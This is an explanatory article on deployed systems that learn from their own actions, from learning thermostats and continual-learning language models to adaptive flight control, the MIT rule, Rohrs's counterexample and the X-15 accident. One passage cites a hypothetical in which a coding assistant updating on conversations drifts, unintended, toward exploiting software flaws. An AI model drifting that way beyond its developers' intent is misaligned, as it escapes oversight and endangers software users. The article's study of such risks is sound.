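# How a deployed system can learn from its own actions, and why the loop can become unstable

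## What it means for a system to learn from its own actions

A deployed system is one in real use, rather than one still being trained or tested. It learns from its own actions when the record of what it did and what followed changes its parameters, the stored numbers that determine what it does next. A heating controller may have two or three parameters. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions. For decades, engineers have built machines that revise their own parameters, a practice called adaptive control. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so the settings that suited take-off suit the landing less well, and an adaptive autopilot revises them in flight. Some developers of language models are now attempting the same thing with far more parameters and a much vaguer measure of success.

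A system that learns from its own actions is hard to keep stable because it helps produce the data it learns from. An error in its parameters leads to a poor action, which skews the data used to set the next parameters.

### The loop in four steps

A home thermostat is a simple example of the whole cycle. Google's Nest thermostats can start heating before a scheduled time so that the house is warm by then. According to Google's *Learn about Early-On*, the thermostat takes a few days after installation to learn how long the home takes to heat and cool, and it doesn't preheat until then. After that, it might turn on at 5:30 to reach 72°F by 6:00 PM, and it keeps adjusting its estimate for as long as it runs.

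In a hypothetical turn of the loop, the system acts by starting the heating at 5:30, then records that the house reached 72°F at 6:10. The outcome is evaluated, here by subtracting the target time of 6:00, which shows that the house was ten minutes late. An update rule, the formula that turns recorded actions and outcomes into a change of parameters, then lowers the stored estimate of how fast the house warms, so the heating starts earlier the next day.

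The arithmetic is easiest to follow for heat loss. Engineers often describe a house by its resistance R, which measures how strongly the walls and windows impede the flow of heat, and its capacitance C, which measures how much heat the house stores per degree. With the heating off, the indoor temperature falls each hour by roughly the difference between indoors and outdoors multiplied by the leak rate, 1/(RC). Suppose the controller's stored leak rate is 0.020 per hour and it is 20 degrees colder outside than inside. The predicted fall over the next hour is 0.4 degrees, but the measured fall is 0.5 degrees, which would fit a leak rate of 0.025. A cautious update rule moves the estimate a fifth of the way, to 0.021, in case the extra tenth of a degree came from somebody opening a door.

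An outcome usually has causes other than the system's action, such as an opened door, which makes the action's effect difficult to learn. In *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026) fitted a model of this kind to thermostat records from 74 American houses. They used only overnight records, when sunlight and the occupants' comings and goings disturb the temperature least. Earlier researchers using daily averages got weak fits. The 2026 method learns from data without a loop, because it uses past records to work out how large a heater each house needs, and the answer does not go back into the thermostat.

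Radecki and Hencey (2016), in *Online Model Estimation for Predictive Thermal Control of Buildings*, came closer to a loop. Their method estimates a building's thermal parameters online, meaning while the building is in operation, for a controller that plans heating and cooling ahead. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and corrects each estimate according to how uncertain it is. The filter first estimates the thermal parameters when other sources of heat are known or limited, and only then estimates the unknown sources. Otherwise, heat from a crowded room could make the insulation seem better than it is. Radecki and Hencey tested the method on simulated buildings, not on real ones with occupants.

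### Where a system can keep experience

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that the team no longer uses a certain library. The assistant can store that correction in four places, two of which don't require changing its parameters.

The nearest place to store a correction is the current context, which is the conversation so far and any files that come with it. The model processes this text when it composes an answer, so a correction there works at once. The context can be long. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, equates 128,000 tokens (word fragments) with a 300-page book, and some models accept a million tokens or more. The correction is lost when the conversation ends, and the model's parameters are unchanged.

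External memory lasts longer. Software around the model writes a note to a file or database and puts it back into the context of a later conversation. This is how chatbots recall a user's name. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it much as it would a web link or an attached file. Here too the parameters stay fixed, but the behaviour of the whole system changes. A loop can form through notes as easily as through weights, with a mistaken note leading to a mistaken action, which leads to another mistaken note. However, a person can read a note and delete it.

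The third place is the model's weights (its parameters) or an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the main network stays fixed. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models with LoRA adapters. Training either the weights or an adapter changes the system's parameters, since the system also uses the adapter's numbers to compute its answers. The programmer's correction could then carry over to later conversations without a note to look up, but nobody could find the correction by reading the numbers.

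Finally, the developer can gather corrections from many users and train a new version. This also changes the parameters, but the deployed version stays the same until the developer replaces it. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. If the new training data include conversations with the old version, this is still a feedback loop, but it is slow, and the developer can test each new version before deploying it.

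### What an update can change

The leak rate is a coefficient in an equation whose form is already fixed. It has a physical meaning, so an engineer can recognise an absurd value. Lee and colleagues call models of this type gray-box, because their structure comes from physics and their numbers come from data.

A causal model also represents which causes have which effects and how strong those effects are. Suppose the heating controller also works the blinds, and its records show that the house warms quickly on mornings when the blinds are open. Open blinds may warm the house, or the occupants may open them on sunny mornings, when the roof and walls are warming anyway. An update can change the size of the supposed effect or remove the effect from the model. If the model wrongly includes the effect, the controller would open the blinds on a cold grey morning and get no warmth. Records of what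 the occupants did cannot always show which explanation is right, so the controller may have to open the blinds on mornings it chooses itself. Such an action, set by the system itself, is called an intervention, and the update has to treat it differently from an event the system merely observed.

A neural network usually has no equation to inspect. Training adjusts very many weights together, and a weight that helps with one task generally helps with others, so training on new material can damage old abilities. Researchers first saw this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is no less of a problem in large language models. It also makes an update harder to check. One can compare a coefficient's new value with its old one, but a new version of a network has to be tested on a wide range of tasks, and the tests may miss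 some of the damage.

### Feedback, stability and drift

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the inputs or data it later receives. Negative feedback counteracts a deviation, as when a house cools and the heating comes on to warm it again. Positive feedback increases the deviation. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, and engineers mostly worry about positive feedback.

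A learning thermostat has a fast loop, which corrects the temperature, and a slow loop, which corrects its estimate of when to start heating. The slow loop is normally negative feedback too, because if the house reaches the target temperature late, the thermostat starts earlier the next time. But it can become positive feedback if the thermostat sets its target by when the occupants get up and the warmth wakes them. If the house is warm at 6:30, they are up by 6:20, so the target moves to 6:20, and the next day they are up by 6:10. After a week they are getting up before 5:30. The thermostat records every morning as a success because the house was warm when people got up.

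A loop is stable if a small disturbance dies away or at least stays small. Negative feedback helps keep a loop stable but does not guarantee it. If the controller corrected its estimate of the leak rate by more than twice the error it had found, the new estimate would be wrong in the opposite direction and by a larger amount, and the next correction would be larger still.

Drift is a change in parameters or behaviour that no one chose and that is too gradual to see in any single update, like the household's ten minutes a day. Parameters can also drift while behaviour still looks good. In mild weather, when indoors and outdoors are at nearly the same temperature, the leak rate hardly affects comfort, so small measurement errors can push the system's estimate of it a long way before the first cold night exposes the error. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case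 involving a language model, in which a coding assistant updates its weights from conversations, including some with security researchers doing legitimate work, and steadily gets better at exploiting software flaws though nobody intended it.

### Why anyone wants a system that changes in use

One reason to update a deployed model is that conditions change. At the German engineering company Bosch, new product configurations keep entering production while old ones stay in operation, and the models that predict when machines need maintenance must work for all of them. The machines generate too much sensor data for Bosch to store it all and retrain from scratch. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compares methods for this problem, using Bosch records that cover 25 configurations over five years. Continual learning methods, which update a model on new data while protecting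 what it learned before, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new data) and other forms of online learning, so the result is mainly evidence that the method of updating matters, and only indirect evidence that a model should be updated at all.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded actions more likely), and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation that needs continuous updating. This is their "big world hypothesis", described on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

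The other reason is that a system with fixed parameters repeats the same mistake on the same input until someone intervenes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter issue from mid-2026, describes this pattern in companies that use AI agents. A user corrects the system, someone patches the instructions and closes the ticket, and eventually the same class of mistake comes back. The system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Supplying the missing lessons as text at the start of every session works, but the company pays to process the same text each time.

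Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a separate solution such as changing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* illustrates this view by noting that aeroplanes never needed to flap their wings, but it also raises a doubt. Learning from text in the context probably recombines abilities the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. Whether the weights need to change therefore depends largely on what the system has to learn. A note can record the name of a discontinued library, but it may not capture an experienced employee's judgement about which customer complaints are urgent.

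### Which systems learn in use in December 2026

The leading general-purpose models still appear to have fixed weights while people use them, and to change when their developers release new versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Transformer both described them this way in January 2026, although Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within the year. On 24 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), published the same month, reports experiments in which a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself, but it does not describe a product in use. Most of this evidence comes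 from outside the companies. Developers disclose little about how often they alter a model in service, so small unannounced changes remain possible.

Narrower products do update themselves, including Nest thermostats and the social media ranking algorithms that adjust to users' interests in real time. Among language models, the clearest case is the one that suggests the next edit in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor's developers retrain this model on the suggestions users accept and reject. By March 2026 they had extended the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The developers test each version before release and keep its weights fixed until the next one arrives,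 so this is in effect the ordinary release cycle shortened from months to hours.

The label "continual learning" does not reliably identify products that learn from their own actions. In June, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) applied it to a feature from the machine-vision company MVTec for adapting to changing production environments. But a model can adapt to new products on a factory line without ever training on the results of its own decisions. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups with some version of continual learning at the core of their business. It finds that the cheaper forms, such as stored memories and revised instructions, are arriving first, with a person approving the changes. It expects routine weight updates to take hold first in high-volume, high-value work where the feedback is clear. Code suggestions, which a user accepts or rejects within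 seconds, fit that description well.

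## How a controller adjusts its own coefficients, and how speed makes it unstable

Engineers can calculate in advance whether the updates to a controller with one or two coefficients will settle, which nobody can do for a code-suggestion model. The calculation shows how a learning rule that looks sensible can make a stable machine unstable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that practitioners have good reason to distrust adaptive control. Several designs had faults that were not obvious at first and usually appeared as unexpected instability.

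### The identifier and the calculator

An ordinary controller compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference, called the error, using fixed coefficients. The most important coefficient is usually the gain, which multiplies the error, so a controller with a high gain reacts strongly even to a small error. An adaptive controller has two more parts. An identifier estimates how the controlled process behaves from its recorded inputs and outputs. A calculator then works out coefficients that suit this estimate and installs them in the controller.

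Suppose an adaptive controller has to run a motor at 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the identifier estimates that each volt adds 50. The calculator sets 20 volts. If each volt really adds only 40, the motor reaches 800, the identifier revises its estimate to 40, and the calculator sets 25 volts. The calculator always treats the current estimate as exact, even if it rests on a single reading. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. It keeps the design simple, because engineers can use any method of choosing coefficients for a known process, but the controller doesn't account for how uncertain the estimate is.

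In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described an alternative called dual control. A dual controller acts cautiously while its estimate is uncertain, and probes the process to improve that estimate. It must probe enough to learn, but not so much that control suffers. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) call the right balance the grand goal of the field. Most practical designs still rely on certainty equivalence.

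The stability of such a design depends heavily on how far apart three time scales are. The control loop might respond within a second, as the motor picks up speed. The learning, which revises the estimate and the coefficients, might take a minute. The process might change over months, as the bearings wear. When these times are far apart, the coefficients hardly move while the motor responds, so an engineer can analyse the loop as if they were fixed, and the learning still keeps up with the wear. When the learning is nearly as fast as the loop, the controller adjusts its coefficients again before the effect of the last adjustment has shown up in the measurements, and the analysis no longer holds.

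### The MIT rule

The source of the instability is visible in the oldest well-known update rule, the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1958. The rule adjusts a coefficient directly, without a separate identifier, by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the coefficient in the direction that reduces the squared error. Neural networks are trained in much the same way.

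Control engineers describe a process by a transfer function, a fraction in which s means taking the rate of change. If the process is 1/(s² + as + b), its output y satisfies y″ + ay′ + by = u, where u is the input. A weight on a spring behaves like this, with a as the friction and b as the stiffness. Suppose the process also multiplies its input by a gain kₚ. The controller multiplies a command R by an adjustable coefficient k and sends the result to the process. A software reference model has the same form but uses the desired gain kₘ, so its output yₘ is what the process should produce. The correct setting is k = kₘ/kₚ, but the controller can't calculate it because kₚ is unknown.

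The error is e = y − yₘ, and the rule tries to reduce e²/2. A small change in k changes this quantity by e times the resulting change in y. Because the process and the model differ only in gain, that change in y is proportional to yₘ. The update rule is therefore

dk/dt = −g·e·yₘ

where g sets the speed of learning. The derivation treats k as constant while the process responds, although the rule itself keeps changing k. That is a good approximation only if k changes slowly.

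With a constant command R, the model's output settles at kₘR/b. If g absorbs the fixed factor 1/b, the rule becomes dk/dt = −g·kₘ·R·e. The process obeys y″ + ay′ + by = kₚ·k·R. Differentiating this once and substituting the update rule gives

y‴ + ay″ + by′ + g·kₘ·kₚ·R²·(y − yₘ) = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz test is a standard check on whether the solutions of such an equation die away. When a and b are positive, the test shows that the error dies away if g·kₘ·kₚ·R² is less than ab and grows if this product is greater than ab.

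Suppose a = b = 1 and g·kₘ·kₚ = 1. A command of R = 0.7 gives R² = 0.49, which is below 1, and each swing of the error is about a quarter the size of the one before. A command of R = 1.1 gives R² = 1.21, and each swing is about a third larger than the last. The process, the learning speed and the starting coefficient are the same in both cases. Someone could test the controller for months at commands below 1 and find nothing wrong, which helps explain why Anderson calls the rule's failure unpredictable. The process is stable for any fixed k, so the instability comes entirely from the learning.

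The command R appears squared because a larger R both makes the output more sensitive to k and multiplies the update. The process also takes time to respond, so k keeps rising past the right value and then has to come back down. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that this kind of lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter makes the rule dangerous.

Reducing g tenfold raises the largest safe command from 1 to about 3.2, but learning then takes about ten times as long. A better remedy here is to divide the update by 1 + R², which engineers call normalisation. The quantity in the stability test becomes R²/(1 + R²), which stays below 1 however large the command. Normalisation does not help if the process has more lag than the engineer allowed for, since ab may then be the wrong limit.

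### Rohrs's counterexample

During the 1960s and 1970s, theorists replaced the MIT rule with update rules that came with proofs of stability. In the method they used, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, the designer defines an energy-like quantity that combines the output error with the parameter error, then chooses an update rule under which this quantity can never increase. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their controllers would remain stable from any starting point.

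The proofs assumed the designer knew the form of the process, including its relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between an action and its effect. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens without that assumption. Real machines always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as the flexing of a shaft, and are always subject to some disturbance, such as mains hum.

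Their process was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's designer knows only about the part 2/(s + 1), which settles at twice its input and covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance every second. The other part responds roughly fifteen times as fast and leaves slow signals almost unchanged, so it is easy to overlook. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller has two adjustable gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. The loop is stable at their starting values of 1.14 and 0.65. Without the fast part, the ideal values would be 1.5 and 1.

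Rohrs and colleagues simulated this controller with several commands and disturbances, where t is the time in seconds:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | output and gains grow, then the system becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | the system settles |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but the feedback gain drifts until the system is unstable |
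| 0 | 3.0, constant | output holds steady for a long time, then the system becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the controlled process lags its input by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. By the time a correction takes effect, the error has changed sign, so the correction adds to it. At 8 radians per second the lag is 133 degrees, and a command at that frequency does no harm.

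The last two rows of the table are more worrying because their disturbances cause trouble without that exact half-cycle lag. The update rule multiplies the error by the measured signal and adds up the results over time. When both contain the same oscillation, the product can have a nonzero average, so the total keeps growing even though the error doesn't. In the constant case, ignoring the fast part, a disturbance of 3 leaves a measured error of 3/(1 + 2K), where K is the feedback gain. The error falls from 1 when K is 1 to 0.14 when K is 10, but it never reaches zero, so the rule keeps raising K. With fixed gains, the loop would be stable up to a K of about 17, where the neglected fast part makes it oscillate. The adaptive controller's performance appears to keep improving until K reaches that limit.

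A smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods unless someone corrected this reaction to disturbances. They also argued that the obvious fix, filtering out high frequencies, would not work.

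### The replies

Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist who co-invented one of the criticised algorithms, responded in 1983 with an analysis that traced much of the trouble to the signals in the example. A constant command of 2 cannot determine two gains. Feedback and command gains of 1 and 1.5 make the output settle at the command, but so do gains of 10 and 10.5. Because the steady output is the same for both pairs, even a small disturbance can push the gains along the line of equally good pairs towards the limit of 17. A command that varies enough, a property engineers call persistent excitation, would hold the gains in place, provided it varied slowly enough for the simple model to describe the process well. The command at 16.1 radians per second varies enough, but at a frequency where the model is badly wrong.

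Anderson writes that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms" and places it among the failures that engineers can explain and avoid. Rohrs and colleagues had already conceded that a designer can keep fast oscillations out of the command, but they added that a designer cannot keep them out of disturbances. Changing the update rule itself is therefore the stronger answer. Annaswamy and Fradkov list many proposals for doing so, some of which appeared at about the same time as the counterexample.

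One such change is a dead zone, which stops the update whenever the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. Another, leakage, constantly pulls each parameter slightly back towards a preset value. A third caps the parameters. In Rohrs's example, a cap of 5 on the feedback gain would leave plenty of room for the ideal value of 1 and stop the drift far short of 17. Each change has a drawback. A dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, leakage pulls even correct parameters off their true values, and a cap can only be set by someone who knows roughly where the danger begins. These drawbacks are modest, which undercuts the conclusion that adaptive control was impractical. Rohrs and colleagues were nevertheless right about the algorithms they tested, whose stability proofs no longer applied once the process had a little unmodelled lag.

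### A model that is good only near the current controller

The fast part of Rohrs's process does little harm at low gain but makes the loop unstable at high gain. Anderson concludes from cases like this that an estimate of a process is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so changing the controller based on the estimate may itself cause instability.

Without feedback, the outputs of the process 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) and the simpler model 1/(s + 1) never differ by more than 8 per cent of the final value after a sudden change of input. An identifier with slightly noisy measurements could easily select the simpler model. With a feedback gain of 1, neither overshoots its target. With a gain of 100, the simpler model predicts a fast, smooth rise, but the real process overshoots by about 58 per cent and oscillates before settling.

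The reverse also happens. Given a constant input and no feedback, the output of 1/s grows without limit, while the output of 1/(s + 1) levels off. Under feedback with a gain of 100, the two systems behave almost identically. A model's fit to the existing record is therefore a poor guide to whether it will suit a new controller.

Certainty equivalence makes this dangerous because it treats the estimated model as exact. The model 1/(s + 1) is stable at any gain, so the calculation can raise the gain from 1 to 100 in a single step. A safer design limits each change, gathers data under the new controller and estimates the process again before making another change. In the example, the real process overshoots by about 4 per cent at a gain of 5 and about 14 per cent at a gain of 10. The simple model cannot overshoot, so even the smaller figure shows that the model is incomplete, provided noise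 doesn't hide the overshoot. An engineer who raised the gain in steps would find the fault long before reaching 100.

The closer the loop already is to instability, the smaller the step has to be. The Vinnicombe metric measures the distance between two controllers, taking into account how they behave inside a feedback loop. If the distance between the current and proposed controllers is smaller than the current loop's stability margin, measured on a matching scale, the new loop is guaranteed to be stable. But the engineer has to estimate that margin from data too, and a small step doesn't protect against instability if the process changes before the next measurement.

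Small steps work well with slow adaptation, which gives the effects of one change time to appear before the next. But a controller that learns this way can be wrong for a long time after the process changes. That may be acceptable when a bearing wears but not when an aircraft re-enters the atmosphere.

Another approach, multiple model adaptive control, avoids gradual learning by keeping a set of models, each with a controller designed in advance. It switches to the controller whose model best matches recent data. This can react much faster to a large change, but it chooses the new controller using data gathered under the previous one, so the new controller may perform badly. Anderson's review of failures and remedies also covers this approach.

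### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. After its release from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, it could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to steer. The surfaces quickly became effective again during the descent. The strength of the control loop is the controller's gain multiplied by the effect of the surfaces, so a gain that was harmless at the top of the climb could be far too high a minute or two later.

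The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, to deal with this. The MH-96 had no identifier to estimate the aerodynamics. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller automatically raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep this self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, below a preset size. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, say its designers built the system to operate at the cusp of instability.

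It worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots rated it much better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry than the fixed-gain systems of the other two X-15s. Its designers built it without needing accurate aerodynamic data. According to a pilot's assessment in the NASA report, it left the pilot time to check the instruments and even do some sightseeing.

The MH-96 was vulnerable because it raised its gain when it detected no oscillation, and an oscillation can be absent or hidden for reasons other than low gain. Slack in the control linkage could keep a small oscillation from starting while the gain rose well past the critical value, until a larger movement took up the slack and the aircraft shook. Large or rapid commands from the pilot could also saturate the electronics, so that the oscillation no longer showed in the signal that set the gain. The gain then rose when it should have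 fallen. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because pitch control had used up all the movement of the tail surfaces that controlled both pitch and roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its last flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what happened. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights for a computer and the instruments. A planned rocking of the wings went beyond its intended angle, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. Ground controllers told Adams that the heading looked good. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

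The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, but upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, simulates the accident using a model of the aircraft's full motion and a reconstruction of the MH-96. The reconstruction filtered the controller's output to isolate the frequencies at which instability was likely, then compared the size of the filtered signal with a fixed threshold. It lowered the gain when the signal was above the threshold and raised it when the signal was below. The simulation represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of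 effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive, with the gain in a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings too far during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, and it never came out of its spin. Dydek and colleagues attributed the real aircraft's recovery to the pilot's technique, which their controller could not reproduce.

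Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which combined gains designed in advance for ten points along the flight path with a limited adaptive correction. It also accounted for the limits of the control surfaces, so it did not adjust its parameters in response to errors caused by saturation. With this controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the flight. They concluded that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation does not support so broad a claim, because the size and location of the fault were assumed and the real failure also affected the pilot's instruments. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) were more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, where they asked how the interplay between controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

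NASA reviewed the accident almost half a century later and found several causes. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, identify it as the only fatal accident up to then of a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, stress that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments together affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the arcing probe, which managers had allowed on board without environmental testing because they did not consider it critical to flight. They judge that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams's very heavy workload and the two display modes of his main attitude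 instrument may also have led him to make corrections that worsened the yaw.

The adaptive controller was still part of the cause. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from the limit cycle, which they think Adams could probably have prevented by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Engineers had known for years that the MH-96 tended to oscillate. NASA (2015) notes that they considered the oscillation benign within its own subsystem, and quotes Orr's explanation that "because it was coupled with other failures, it did cause an accident".

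The X-15 is therefore imperfect evidence that fast learning causes instability. Evidence from earlier flights suggests that the gain stayed too high as the air thickened because slack or saturation hid the oscillation that should have made the controller lower it. The X-15 is better evidence that a controller working close to instability needs a reliable warning sign, and that a fixed limit on its gain is useful when that sign fails. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. In normal flight, that controller is meant to leave its gain almost unchanged.

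## Why a system that performs well can stop learning

The better a controller works, the steadier it holds its output, and steady signals contain little information about how the process would respond to a different action. Even when learning is slow, the parameters may then drift far from their true values with no visible effect on performance.

### How feedback hides the parameters

Suppose a process follows

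y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t)

where y is the output's deviation from its target, u is the controller's action, a is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step, and b is the strength of the action. The true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The controller pushes against each deviation with u = −K·y, and K is 1. Substituting this into the equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − bK)·y(t) = 0.4·y(t)

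Each deviation shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in one step, which is good control. But the record determines only that a − b = 0.4, so every pair of estimates with that difference, such as a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, fits it perfectly.

A certainty-equivalence controller, which treats its estimates as exact, might now choose K = a/b to cancel each deviation in a single step. The wrong estimates give K = 5 instead of the correct 1.8. The real process then multiplies each deviation by 0.9 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.6, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 60 per cent at every step. This happens even though the model had the right form and the measurements were perfect, and a longer record would not have helped.

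*Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, calls this a lack of identifiability due to feedback. Parameters are identifiable if the data determine their true values. Here, raising the estimate of b by any amount and the estimate of a by K times that amount leaves the fit unchanged, so the equally good estimates form a line. A related problem can arise with the log of a heating system. The heating works hardest when the house is coldest, so a naive fit could suggest that heating makes houses cold. That conclusion reverses cause and effect in the controller's own rule, which is to heat more when the house is colder.

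Changing the gain distinguishes the true values from the wrong estimates. With K = 1.5, deviations shrink to 15 per cent of their size, whereas the wrong estimates predict 35 per cent. Combining this measurement with the one at the earlier gain gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. A push unrelated to y also works, because a push of 1 moves the output by 0.5, whereas the wrong estimates predict 0.1.

### Persistent excitation

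Control engineers have an exact condition for enough variation. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector φ(t), which in the example is (y, u). The vector is persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number c such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ c·I, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality is between matrices. For a process measured in steps, a sum replaces the integral. In plain words, every weighted combination of the signals has to vary by at least a fixed amount in every window of time. The example fails the test because K·y + u is always zero, however much y moves. The word "persistent" matters as well, since a lively week when engineers first install the controller does not satisfy the condition for the following year.

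Bernhardsson and Åström also rank signals by how many parameters they can determine. A constant signal can determine one parameter, and a single sine wave can determine two. Random noise can determine any number, given enough time.

Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* that even a sufficiently varied command doesn't guarantee learning at any particular speed. An engineer chooses the command, but the update rule uses signals inside the loop, which also depend on the current parameters. If the parameters are far from their correct values, those signals may vary little even when the command varies a lot. In the adaptive systems they studied, convergence became slower the further the system started from the correct values, with no lower limit on its speed. Such a system may also fail to stay bounded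 under disturbances.

Some newer methods weaken the condition by storing informative data and reusing it. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) treats excitation as information accumulated over the whole record, so past variation still counts. This works while the process stays the same. If the process changes, the most informative data in memory may describe how it behaved before the change.

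### Bursting

With too little excitation, the parameters can drift into a region where the loop is unstable. The usual result is bursting, a long quiet period followed by a sudden, temporary instability. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces it to a very small model. The real process is

y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + d + u(t)

where θ₀ is an unknown coefficient and d is a constant push that the engineer left out of the model. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ and ignores d:

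u(t) = −θ̂(t)·y(t) + y₀

If the estimate were right and d were zero, the output would reach its target y₀ in one step. The estimator then compares the new output with θ̂·y + u, the value it predicted from the previous output y and action u. If e is the difference, the estimator adds to θ̂ a normalised step like the one that tamed the MIT rule:

γ·e·y / (α + y²)

Here γ sets the speed of learning, and α keeps the denominator away from zero.

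The system can rest with the output exactly at y₀ and the estimate at θ₀ + d/y₀. The estimate is wrong by d/y₀ because, at a constant output of y₀, a push of d has the same effect as adding d/y₀ to the coefficient. The prediction error is zero, so the system does not correct the estimate.

To see whether the system stays at rest, follow a small deviation Δy in the output and a small deviation Δθ in the estimate. Write r for d/y₀, and p for γ·y₀²/(α + y₀²), the share of an error that the estimator removes in one step. To a first approximation,

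Δy(t+1) = −r·Δy(t) − y₀·Δθ(t)

Δθ(t+1) = −(p·r/y₀)·Δy(t) + (1 − p)·Δθ(t)

The matrix of these four coefficients has trace 1 − p − r and determinant −r. By the standard test for such a pair of equations, deviations die away for positive r only if

d/y₀ < 1 − p/2

With α = γ = 0.1 and y₀ = 1, the limit is about 0.95, so a push of 0.9 is harmless but a push of 1.0 makes the system burst. Slower learning raises the limit only slightly, and never above 1. An operator watching only the output could not tell which side of the limit the system was on, because the resting output is exactly on target either way.

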